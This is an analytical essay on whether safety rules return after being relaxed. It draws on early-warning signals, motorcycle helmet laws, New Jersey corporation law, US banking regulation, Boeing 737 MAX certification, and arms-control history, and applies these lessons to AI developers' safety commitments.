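Neither experiment measured hysteresis. Centola and colleagues never withdrew the confederates, and Andreoni and colleagues never made blue the better color again. Both teams measured the point at which a group leaves one state, and we can only infer from the payoffs that the group would be slow to return.

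### Warning signs before a collapse

Average compliance in the model barely falls before a collapse, but the small fluctuations around the average may give more warning. After a small disturbance u, a system returns to its stable state at a rate λ (lambda):

du/dt = −λu

At a fold, the stable state merges with an unstable one. A system moves back toward the stable state and away from the unstable one, so where they meet, the pull disappears and λ is zero. In the fold equation, dx/dt = r + x − x³, the rate λ equals 3x² − 1. It falls from 2 at r = 0 to zero at the threshold, where x = 0.577. Ecologists call this decline critical slowing down.

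When recovery is slow, the effects of one shock last into the next measurement, so successive measurements become more alike (their autocorrelation rises). Shocks also accumulate before they fade, so the variance rises. The table gives approximate figures for the compliance model with e = 1, a = 2 and 1% random switching, assuming the shocks are small and stay the same size.

| Pressure (collapse at 2.73) | Compliance | Time to recover halfway from a small shock | Autocorrelation over one unit of time | Variance, compared with the first row |
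|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.7 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 98% | 1.7 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 2.7 | 95% | 5.6 | 0.88 | 7.8 |

Compliance falls by less than four percentage points while the variance rises almost eightfold.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a rare test on a whole ecosystem. Researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored an untouched lake next to it. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganizing by then, so it is unclear whether they came early enough to prevent it.

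The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings complain in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that people who propose early warning indicators rarely estimate how often they will be wrong. They find that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favorable assumptions. If a collapse happens once in 20 years, and a warning precedes 80% of collapses but also occurs in 20% of the years without a collapse, we would expect 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones in a century.

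Rising variance can be a false alarm, because variance also rises when shocks get bigger, as they might in an election year, even if no threshold is near. Slow recovery can be a false alarm too, since it can occur in a system with only one stable state. If developers' costs are spread over a range only slightly wider than a, each departure causes almost one more, and a disturbance takes a long time to die out even though the rule cannot tip. A rule can also collapse without warning after a sudden jump in pressure or one large shock. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review, distinguishes the cases where generic indicators work from those that need system-specific methods.

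Studying only systems that collapsed makes the indicators seem better than they are. Some of those systems will have collapsed by chance, and these drift away from their stable state just before they collapse, which looks like slowing down.

There is too little data on AI rules for these tests. An analyst would need roughly 75 measurements at each level of pressure for the difference in autocorrelation between the first two rows of the table to be twice its standard error. With one measurement every three months, this would take nearly 19 years at each level, with nothing else changing. With only ten developers, compliance moves in steps of ten percentage points, so the fluctuations in the table would not show up. A country that has changed its AI rules three times offers only three chances to test a warning sign, and a coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. Pooling many countries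 would help only if their rules changed independently, but governments copy and compete with one another.

### Is "tipping point" the right name?

Some critics think that researchers should mostly stop looking for tipping points in society. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) count more than 2,200 papers on the subject in climate research and complain that the term now covers topics as different as ocean currents and food waste. The term also suggests a precise threshold where there may be none. For example, in some climate models, the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses in some runs but not others under identical emissions. They think the problem is worse in social systems, where a change that looks abrupt often has causes going back decades, and attributing it to the most recent cause hides the earlier ones.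 The original example, in which American neighborhoods supposedly "tipped" from white to Black past a certain share of non-white residents, is also disputed. The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit had warned in 2023 that researchers were overusing the concept for social change.

Kopp and colleagues also object that talk of negative tipping points makes social changes seem inevitable. This objection applies to safety rules. The reference-book chapter *Social tipping points* defines such points as thresholds where small changes trigger shifts that are hard to reverse. Calling the loss of a safety rule a tipping point therefore assumes that the rule will be hard to restore.

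*Tipping into Confusion*, a comment on the dispute, defends "tipping point" as shorthand for complicated dynamics in which feedbacks change, and notes that other scientific shorthand, such as "ecosystem services," also has problems. The experiments provide a better defense, since Andreoni and colleagues' threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in their first four conditions. The critics seem right that the term is used loosely, but the concept works well when someone can specify the feedback and measure the threshold. Both are easy in the laboratory because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

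### From students to companies and states

These results are hard to apply to AI developers mainly because experimenters set the payoffs in the lab, while nobody sets them for developers. The naming game and the color game reward people for doing what others do, so mutual support is positive by design. The games can show what follows from that, but not whether a developer finds it easier or harder to comply when its rivals do. In the experiment by Szekely and colleagues, the payoffs didn't dictate how people responded to others. About 37% of people clearly gave more when others gave more or expected it of them, another 37% didn't respond, and 26% gave less when others gave more, like a developer that takes the chance to get ahead when its rivals slow down.

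Group size also matters. One student in a group of 20 is 5% of the group, while one frontier developer may have a third of the market, so a single company could be the whole critical mass, for better or worse. The smaller groups in the color game escaped more often than the groups of 20, but they took longer to make the transition and earned less than groups in any other condition.

Companies can also do things that participants in these games could not, such as signing contracts, buying a rival or lobbying the people who set the penalties. It is hard to say whether this makes a relaxed rule easier or harder to restore. A binding contract would make a joint return to the rule much safer than it was for the students, but the one condition in which students controlled the penalties suggests that rules written by the industry itself may work poorly. States usually have no authority above them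 to impose penalties, so they may be closer to the minimum-effort groups that could communicate but not punish.

The time scales also differ greatly. A session of the color game lasted less than 75 minutes, and students earned $36 on average. A board that has dropped a safety commitment may have reassigned the staff and promised investors a faster schedule, and laboratory groups have no such decisions to undo.

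The importance of expectations probably carries over best, because it depends more on the structure of the payoffs than on anyone's psychology. If complying is worthwhile only when enough rivals comply, a company has to guess what they will do, as the students did. It would be inexpensive to poll developers publicly on whether they would resume a dropped test if most of the others did.

The lesson about fines applies less uniformly. A company that already treats penalties as a cost of business has little goodwill to lose, and would probably respond to a larger fine much as drivers do. But some safety work depends on engineers who do more than anyone requires because they think it matters. For them, a token fine could be worse than none, and the day-care results suggest that repealing it might not undo the damage.

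## Historical cases of deregulation and attempts to restore the rules

Governments have sometimes dropped a safety rule and later tried to bring it back. These episodes are less controlled than experiments, but they involve real legislatures and companies and last for decades. Four American cases are well documented: motorcycle helmet laws, corporation law in New Jersey, the separation of commercial from investment banking, and the certification of airliners. Only the helmet laws come close to being a test of hysteresis, because in the other three cases the pressure that loosened the rule never clearly eased.

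### Motorcycle helmets

Before 1966, no US state required motorcyclists to wear helmets. That year, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set standards for state road safety programs, and the motorcycle standard of 1967 called for universal helmet laws, which cover riders of every age. A state that refused could lose 10% of its federal highway construction money. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that 22 states had universal laws by the end of 1967 and 47 had them by 1975.

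The Secretary then prepared to penalize the three states that still had no universal law. Congress responded by abolishing the penalty. By 1978, 25 states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders, typically those under 18.

Congress tried again in 1991 with milder incentives. States with both a universal helmet law and a seat belt law qualified for extra grants. States without both kept their federal highway money but had to move 1.5% of it, and later 3%, into their own safety programs. Congress dropped this penalty too, in November 1995. Today, 17 states have universal helmet laws, according to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire have no helmet law, and the other states' laws cover only some riders.

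| Date | Federal pressure on states without a universal law | States with one |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1966 | None | 0 |
| 1975 | Threatened loss of highway money | 47 |
| 1980 | None | 19 |
| End of 1992 | Grants withheld, some highway money to be redirected | 25 |
| May 1999 | None | 22 |
| 2025 | None | 17 |

The most striking figure for the hysteresis hypothesis is from 1980, when 19 states had a helmet law even though there was no federal penalty for lacking one. No state had such a law before 1966, when there was also no penalty. Twelve of the 19 have kept their laws ever since. The temporary penalty therefore had a permanent effect in a minority of states, as the compliance model predicts for a rule with two stable equilibria. But states might have had better reasons for a helmet law in 1980 than in 1965, because legislators had seen the laws work and motorcyclists were riding almost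 twice as many miles as in 1975.

States that repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws usually restored them soon, as long as the federal government still threatened to withhold highway funds. Michigan repealed its law in 1968 and passed it again in 1969. Kansas limited its law to riders under 21 in 1970 and restored full coverage in 1972. Oklahoma also narrowed its law, in 1969, and restored full coverage in 1975. Illinois was the exception, because its supreme court had struck the law down.

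Without the threat, states seldom restored their laws. Of the 28 states that had abandoned universal coverage by 1983, six restored it between 1982 and 1992: Louisiana, Oregon, Texas, Nebraska, Washington and Maryland. (California's first universal law also took effect in 1992.) Texas dropped its law again in 1997 and Nebraska in 2024. Louisiana dropped its law again in 1999 but restored it in 2004.

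The 1991 penalty may have been strong enough to keep states from repealing universal helmet laws but too weak to make other states restore them, which would suggest two separate thresholds. Preusser and colleagues judge that the 1991 incentives had little effect, since no state after Maryland in 1992 passed a universal law to get the grants or avoid the penalty. But no state repealed its law while the penalty lasted, and four did so within four years of its end.

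This reading has two problems. No state repealed a universal law between 1984 and 1991 either, when there was no penalty, so something else may have kept the laws in place. Also, the states that still had universal laws in 1992 were presumably the ones where helmets had the most support. A small penalty might have changed the outcome only in those states, even if no state's decision depended on its past.

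The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008) credits the federal incentives with getting states to adopt universal laws, and notes that the number of such laws fell after each repeal. This explanation is right about the original penalty but hard to reconcile with the 1990s, when a second penalty failed to get states to adopt the laws. The two penalties differed greatly in size, so the second's failure doesn't show that reviving the first in full would also have failed, and Congress has never tried that.

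### What the repeals did to riders

Deaths among motorcycle operators rose 58%, from 2,727 in 1975 to 4,309 in 1980. This increase cannot all be attributed to the repeals, because motorcycle travel rose by about 81% over the same years. Deaths per mile fell by 13%, while deaths per registered motorcycle rose by 38%. National totals are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the repeals, and comparisons within states are more informative.

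The General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, reviewed 20 such comparisons in 1991. Death rates were consistently lower under universal laws, in most cases by 20% to 40%. Several of the studies followed a state through adoption and repeal, and found that deaths rose after repeal by about as much as they had fallen after adoption. The law's effect on safety was therefore fully reversible, even where a repealed law could not be restored.

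Later cases fit this pattern. In California, motorcycle deaths fell from 523 in 1991 to 327 in 1992, the first year of its universal helmet law. After Texas and Arkansas repealed theirs in 1997, helmet use fell from 97% in both states to 66% in Texas and 52% in Arkansas by the following May. Operator deaths rose by 31% in Texas and 21% in Arkansas between 1996 and 1998, although the Arkansas increase was only from 19 deaths to 23.

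Narrowing the helmet law in Texas also weakened compliance among the young riders it still covered. Those injured after the repeal were less likely to have been wearing helmets than those injured before it. Perhaps police could no longer stop a bareheaded rider without first guessing the rider's age, or young riders copied older ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimates that 22,058 motorcyclists who died between 1976 and 2022 would have survived if every state had required all riders to wear helmets (*Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows*, 2024). That is 11% of all motorcyclist deaths in those years. California accounts for the most, 2,536, but IIHS notes that the state's total stopped growing when it passed such a law.

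Helmet laws are an imperfect parallel for AI rules because states gained no business by letting people ride without helmets. The pressure for repeal came from riders who thought wearing a helmet should be their own choice. The case is useful for studying enforcement and its removal, but not competition between governments.

### New Jersey and Delaware

An American company can choose which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs its internal affairs wherever it operates. In 1888, a New York lawyer named James Dill persuaded politicians in New Jersey that the state could make money by attracting incorporations. New Jersey relaxed its corporation law and collected fees and taxes from the companies that came. The relaxed law let companies own shares in one another, which made it much easier to combine competing firms. By 1899, about half of the largest US corporations were incorporated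 in New Jersey. Delaware copied the law that year and charged less, but it attracted few large companies as long as New Jersey's rules stayed lax.

In February 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson of New Jersey signed seven laws against monopolies and price-fixing, known as the Seven Sisters. The number of new charters in the state declined. The legislature removed the main prohibitions in 1915 and 1917, but companies kept choosing Delaware. By 1917, corporate fees and taxes supplied 36% of Delaware's revenue, and by 1922 more than half of the companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated there. Today, about two thirds of the 500 largest US companies are Delaware corporations.

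This does look like hysteresis, but in where companies were incorporated rather than in the rule. New Jersey lost its position after four years of strict law and could not regain it by restoring the old lax law. Companies that had moved had little reason to return. Delaware's lawyers and judges became expert in corporate disputes, and each decision made the next easier to predict, an example of increasing returns. The legal scholar Roberta Romano added in 1985 that companies can trust a small state that depends on their fees not to turn against them. New Jersey had lost that trust by adopting the strict law.

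Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, argues instead that Delaware took over because the economic structure of New Jersey changed. New Jersey had sold charters because it needed the revenue, but by 1913 it had raised taxes on railroads and inheritances and needed the fees less. If Grandy is right, conditions in New Jersey had changed between 1896 and 1917, even though much of the old law was back, and the loss of the companies is weaker evidence of hysteresis than it seems.

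*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on how often governments compete in this way over labor, the environment, corporate governance and finance. The idea for the survey came from a 2008 conference at which Barney Frank, a senior congressman, described how businesses fought proposed rules by threatening to leave. Lamoreaux asked him whether Congress had any way to assess these threats, and he replied that it was hoping scholars could help.

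A regulatory race requires that firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and that governments set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressures within each jurisdiction produce a variety of rules, and where rules do converge, it is usually because of imitation or deliberate harmonization. In *Antitrust Regulation*, Lamoreaux adds that the story of New Jersey, the most frequently cited race, is "to say the least, overstated."

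Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, reports that some states quickly copied New Jersey's corporation law, but most revised their own laws gradually and kept substantial restrictions. Most also required companies from other states to obey the same laws as local ones, so a New Jersey charter gave less protection than it seemed to. The states that cut back their prosecutions of monopolies were mainly in the East, where large companies had most of their factories and could least easily leave. If fear of losing business had been decisive, those states should have been the most willing to prosecute. Lamoreaux concludes that each state's internal politics mattered more. Enforcement grew stronger in the West, where farmers were powerful.

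States could also revive old laws. In 1908, the journalist Herbert Casson reported that states such as Texas, Missouri and Kansas were suddenly enforcing antitrust laws that had been "a harmless threat for 18 years." Their attorneys general were suing Standard Oil and International Harvester. Because these laws had stayed on the books, the states needed only officials willing to use them.

The substance of the Seven Sisters also returned in federal law. In 1914, a year after New Jersey passed its laws and before it gutted them, Congress passed the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, which restricted anticompetitive conduct throughout the country. A company could choose Delaware's corporation law by filing papers, but it could not escape federal law while it sold goods in the United States. Rules that apply wherever a product is sold are much harder to escape than rules that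 depend on where a company is registered.

### Commercial and investment banking

In banking there was competitive pressure and also, unlike in the first two cases, a disaster that everybody noticed. The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and trade securities. Congress passed it after the bank failures of the Great Depression, when many people believed that dealing in securities had given banks a conflict of interest and made them more likely to fail.

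Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, says the separation of commercial and investment banking came under pressure in the 1980s and ended in 1999. Banks had done well with the new activities regulators had begun to permit, new technology made it easier to combine businesses, and the industry lobbied hard. The rule was already failing in practice before its repeal. In 1998, Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned an investment bank, under a temporary exemption. The new company would have had to sell businesses when the exemption ended unless Congress changed the law. The Treasury and the chairman of the Federal Reserve supported repeal, and both houses of Congress passed it easily. Senator Byron Dorgan, one of the few opponents, predicted that Congress would regret it within ten years.

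In the late 1990s, an attempt to tighten the rules on privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets, helped bring about looser ones. Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that oversees futures markets, proposed asking for public comment on the dangers of these contracts. Senior officials opposed the idea, and the alarmed industry lobbied for legal protection. In 2000, Congress exempted most of these contracts from the agency's oversight.

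The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest overhaul of US financial regulation since the 1930s. It brought most derivatives under oversight, raised capital requirements (the share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners and can absorb losses), restricted banks' trading on their own account, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Act left agencies to write many of the detailed rules. Of the 390 rules it required, they had finished 267 by the end of 2015 and had not yet proposed 83.

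Congress did not restore the separation between commercial and investment banking, although senators introduced bills to do so and both the Republican and Democratic platforms called for it in 2016. One obstacle was that the 2008 crisis had pushed the two kinds of banking closer together. JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns, Bank of America had bought Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies to get support from the Federal Reserve. Restoring the rule after the crisis would have meant breaking up most of the country's largest banks, whereas keeping it in 1999 would have meant blocking mergers and undoing Citigroup.

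The failure to restore the Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking looks like lock-in, but a simpler explanation is that legislators may have thought other rules would do more good. Many economists doubted that the separation would have prevented the 2008 crisis. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks that took few deposits, so the old rule would have allowed both. Dagher also cites studies that dispute whether securities business caused bank failures in the 1930s.

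### From Dodd-Frank to 2026

The Dodd-Frank rules lasted eight years before Congress loosened them. As Dagher reported on ProMarket in 2018, the House tried and failed to repeal the core of the act, and the Senate then passed a bill to ease the rules for small and mid-sized banks. The resulting law raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply those standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it used this power sparingly.

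Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher asset threshold for stricter rules, failed in March 2023 with assets of about $209 billion. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. A Federal Reserve review found that the changes after 2018 and a less assertive style of supervision had made it harder to supervise Silicon Valley Bank effectively. That July, regulators proposed higher capital requirements for all banks above $100 billion. Banks ran a large public campaign against the proposal. In 2024 the Federal Reserve announced a much weaker version, but regulators never adopted either one.

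Financial regulation has since loosened. In November 2025, regulators reduced a capital requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026. The Federal Reserve planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. In 2025, Congress cut the limit on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by nearly half, and the administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff. Neither the pre-2018 threshold nor Glass-Steagall has been restored.

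The bank failures of 2023 suggest that a disaster may not lead to much re-regulation if people hardly feel its effects. The failures should have been a good opportunity to restore rules, because they were large, recent, and partly traceable to a specific loosening. But the government protected all depositors at the two banks that failed in March, no recession followed, and public alarm faded within months.

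### Ten booms and busts

Dagher finds the same sequence in ten financial crises, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of the 2000s. Governments usually loosen financial rules or supervise more lightly before and during a boom. After the crash, voters remove the ruling party, and the new government tightens the rules and often creates new agencies, though the new rules do not always last through the next boom.

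The earliest example is the Bubble Act, which banned new joint-stock companies unless the British Parliament approved them. Parliament enforced the Act after the crash of 1720 and repealed it in 1825, after intense lobbying at the height of another boom. The market crashed the same year, and a series of financial reforms followed.

Spain tightened control of its savings banks with new rules instead of simply going back to those from before 1985. A 1985 law put regional governments in control of the *cajas*, local savings banks that were supposed to spend their profits on social projects. In 1997, a court gave the regions control over zoning as well, so local politicians could influence both the supply of building land and the credit to buy houses. After the crash, the national government barred elected officials from running the cajas and moved their banking business into new commercial banks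 under the Bank of Spain.

Some figures support the pattern. Staff numbers at US financial regulators jumped during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, gradually returned to their old level by the mid-2000s, at the peak of the housing boom, and rose again after 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission's budget stopped growing during the technology boom of the late 1990s and grew rapidly after the crash. But staffing figures can mislead. In Ireland, spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom while the government openly favored light-touch regulation. Dagher therefore relies mainly on historians' accounts of each episode, which leaves more room for judgment than a count would.

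Sweden fits the cycle least well of the ten cases. It lifted long-standing banking rules in the 1980s and had a severe crisis in the 1990s, but supervision did not weaken during the boom, and the later tightening was milder. Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption may dampen the cycle.

Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, model how elections can produce regulatory cycles even though everyone would be better off without them. Voters cannot easily tell capable politicians from incapable ones. When some politicians are incompetent and the electorate is polarized, capable politicians take risks with regulation to signal their ability. In the model, this signaling weakens rules during good times, even without foreign rivals.

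These cycles refute the claim that financial rules, once relaxed, stay relaxed, but they don't show whether there is hysteresis. A crash both frightens voters and ends the competition to lend, so a bank loses less business by complying. If conditions swing far enough, they pass both the holding and the restoring threshold, and rules will come and go whether the thresholds are far apart or identical. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a mild downturn in which competition returned to its earlier level and no further, but the crises in Dagher's study were all severe.

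Post-crisis rules often last well into the next period of calm. The Bubble Act survived for about a century, and the separation of commercial and investment banking lasted 66 years. Fear could not have sustained them for that long, so something else must have kept them in place. Whatever it was, it was either weaker or absent for Dodd-Frank's rules for mid-sized banks, which lasted only eight years.

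### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design of every new American airliner is safe. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. For decades, the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. In 2005, the agency created a program that let manufacturers choose and manage them instead, and it extended the program to Boeing in 2009. Roughly 40 FAA staff eventually oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority.

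Competition made the consequences of this change worse, although it did not cause the change. In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of an existing aircraft that it could sell sooner than a new design. Boeing wanted to avoid any change that would require pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator, because this training would make the MAX more expensive for airlines.

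The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The FAA left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about how the software worked. On October 5, 2018, a new law directed the FAA to delegate still more to manufacturers. On October 29, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 for a similar reason. The two accidents killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months.

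Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, which restores part of the arrangement from before 2009. Supervisors who interfere with these employees face penalties. The FAA may not delegate decisions about new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions itself. But Congress kept delegation, and the FAA could hardly have managed without it.

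Congress and the FAA have since loosened some of the controls they tightened. The 2020 law required modern cockpit alert systems on any airliner certified after December 2022. When two more versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the fleet. The FAA had taken over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some of these planes, in alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. That spring, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years.

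This loosening followed another scare in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production to 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. In October 2025, after judging that Boeing's production had improved, it raised the limit to 42 but kept the inspectors there. The record so far is consistent with the FAA sensibly relaxing the rules as Boeing earns back its trust, but also with the pressure to deliver planes weakening them again.

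Boeing's rivalry with Airbus was as intense in 2020 as in 2011, so the stricter rules returned because of the crashes, not because competition had eased. The return of those rules therefore doesn't show that the old level of enforcement would have been enough to restore them. However, the core of the 2020 law is still in force after six years, which is a fairly long time.

### Comparing the four cases

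| Case | Could those regulated move elsewhere? | Was there a visible disaster? | Did the regulator's staff and legal powers survive? | What returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet laws | No | No, riders died one at a time | States kept theirs, but the federal government lost its power to penalize states | The same rule, in a minority of states |
| New Jersey corporation law | Yes, by filing papers | No | Yes, but most new large companies went to Delaware | Nothing lasting in New Jersey, but a federal law in 1914 |
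| Banking | In part | Yes, in 2008, and a smaller one in 2023 | Yes, and they grew after 2008, with cuts from 2025 | Different rules, loosened from 2018 |
| Aircraft certification | Hardly | Yes, 346 deaths in two crashes | Yes, though the FAA had few staff for the task | Delegation under tighter control |

In the two cases with a visible disaster, Congress passed a major law within about two years. The number of deaths seems to matter less than whether they happen together. In the US, 6,228 motorcyclists died on the road in 2024, about 18 times the number of people killed in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but no state restored its helmet law in response.

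Surviving agencies and laws probably helped too. In 2010 and 2020, Congress could give new duties to existing agencies that already had legal authority over the companies. The attorneys general of 1908 could use laws that were 18 years old. But anyone who wanted to revive the helmet penalty first had to persuade Congress to restore a federal power that it had deliberately removed. If an agency or statute disappears along with a rule, the next government has to rebuild it as well as the rule.

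Only helmet laws returned in their original form, and there the rule is simple and the technology hardly changes. The finance and aviation industries had reorganized under looser rules, and lawmakers wrote new rules to fit the changed industries. Restoration is therefore better judged by whether the protection came back, since new rules can restore protection without repeating the old text, and not every new law restores it. By that measure, the rules for banking and aircraft were partly restored.

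Of the four cases, only New Jersey lost its companies for good. It was also the only one where companies could easily leave, by moving to another state. But New Jersey also had no disaster, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of easy exit from the effect of having no disaster.

### How typical are these cases?

People remember these episodes because something dramatic happened. Delegated aircraft certification would probably have drawn little attention if the MAX had flown safely. Dagher chose ten crises from a well-known list of the most famous bubbles, so every deregulation in the study preceded a crash. The evidence therefore omits cases in which a government relaxed a rule and nothing went wrong, or quietly restored one before any harm occurred.

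This bias probably makes rules look easier to restore than they are, because most of the famous cases are disasters, and disasters bring rules back. But it could also have the opposite effect, since the New Jersey story became famous because the companies never came back. When Carruthers and Lamoreaux looked beyond New Jersey, they found that such races were rare.

Helmet laws avoid the problem because they can be counted completely across all 50 states. From 1976 to 2025, states dropped universal coverage about 37 times and restored it seven times, a recovery rate of roughly one in five. They faced no federal pressure for nearly all of that period. Preusser and colleagues describe four early reversals from the years when the original penalty was in force, and states undid three of them. Strong enforcement seems to make a lost rule much more likely to return, although four cases is a very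 small sample.

*Financial Policymaking after Crises* uses data on 94 countries from 1973 to 2015, including years without crises. It finds that financial crises tend to lead to re-regulation, but only in democracies. This supports the second half of Dagher's cycle with a much less selective sample. Evidence for the first half, in which governments loosen rules during booms, still relies more on famous episodes.

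The close referendums that Zach Freitas-Groff studied are less selective too, but most of the laws that failed in them had never been in force. A direct test of the hypothesis would need a list of repealed safety rules in many fields, showing when the original pressure eased, if it did, and whether the rule then came back. No such list seems to exist. Compiling one would be laborious, mainly because somebody would have to decide what the pressure had been for each rule and how to measure it.

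## The record of arms control

States that sign an arms agreement face competitive pressure, as AI developers do when they promise restraint. Major agreements are few and their start and end dates are well known, so their history is easier to follow than that of most domestic rules.

Arms control may involve two ratchets that can operate independently. Weapons may accumulate because states are reluctant to give up those they have built, and agreements may dwindle because states find it hard to renew those they have left. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, so states do sometimes give up weapons they have built. Yet most of the treaties that helped reduce stockpiles have ended.

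### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the best known of them. If M and N are the arms levels of two countries, then

dM/dt = kN − αM + g

dN/dt = lM − βN + h

The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The constants α and β measure how strongly the expense of each country's own arms holds it back, and g and h are the grievances each country feels whatever the other side does.

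If the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the first settles k/α units higher, and the second responds with (k/α)(l/β) more units. If this product is below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race dies out. The balance is therefore stable if αβ > kl.

The model has no hysteresis. Each country's resting points form a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so there is no second stable state in which the countries could get stuck. With k = l = 1, α = β = 2 and grievances g = h = 10, both countries' arms settle at 10. If the grievances double, arms settle at 20, and if the grievances return to 10, arms also return to 10.

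But arms cannot fall below zero, and budgets have limits. Within these limits, the same equations can produce hysteresis when countries react strongly to each other. Let k = l = 2 and α = β = 1, and suppose neither country can afford more than 100 units of arms. If both start disarmed and feel mild goodwill (g = h = −10), they stay disarmed. If the goodwill turns into even a slight grievance, both arm up to 100. Restoring goodwill to −10 then won't disarm them, because each is reacting to the other's 100 units. Goodwill would have to go beyond −100. Smith cites Brito and Intriligator (1999), who make the related argument that military technologies with increasing returns allow several equilibria, in which case arms control might move rivals from a high one to a low one.

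Evidence is thin for Richardson's equations, which he described as "what people would do if they did not stop to think." *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his own test, which used the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth fitted an unstable race very well, but the fit rests on four data points. Smith points out that pressures inside each country can produce the same growth without any reaction to the rival. Most reviews of later research find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962, until the relationship seemed to break down around 1997.

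In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), an otherwise stable balance can also break down once decisions take longer than a critical time. The late regulator in the compliance model had a similar problem.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed, without a binding treaty, to stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes constant pressure from the Pentagon to resume, and similar pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from his own military. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. The United States followed with underground tests about two weeks later and with atmospheric tests the next spring.

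The yearly totals below come from Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, and include tests by every country.

| Year | Tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Underground tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 (all French) | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
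| 1964 | 1 (Chinese) | 59 | 60 |

In August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed, the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. None of them has tested above ground since.

Restraint returned so soon partly because people were frightened. Fallout from the tests had alarmed the public for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. Restraint was only partial because the superpowers could not agree on inspections. Monitors abroad could detect an atmospheric test, but American officials thought the monitors might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The US had first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963, Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Khrushchev then withdrew the offer, believing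 that inspectors would be spies. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that once the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they finished the treaty in 10 days. Khrushchev had rejected much the same deal in September 1961, just after resuming tests.

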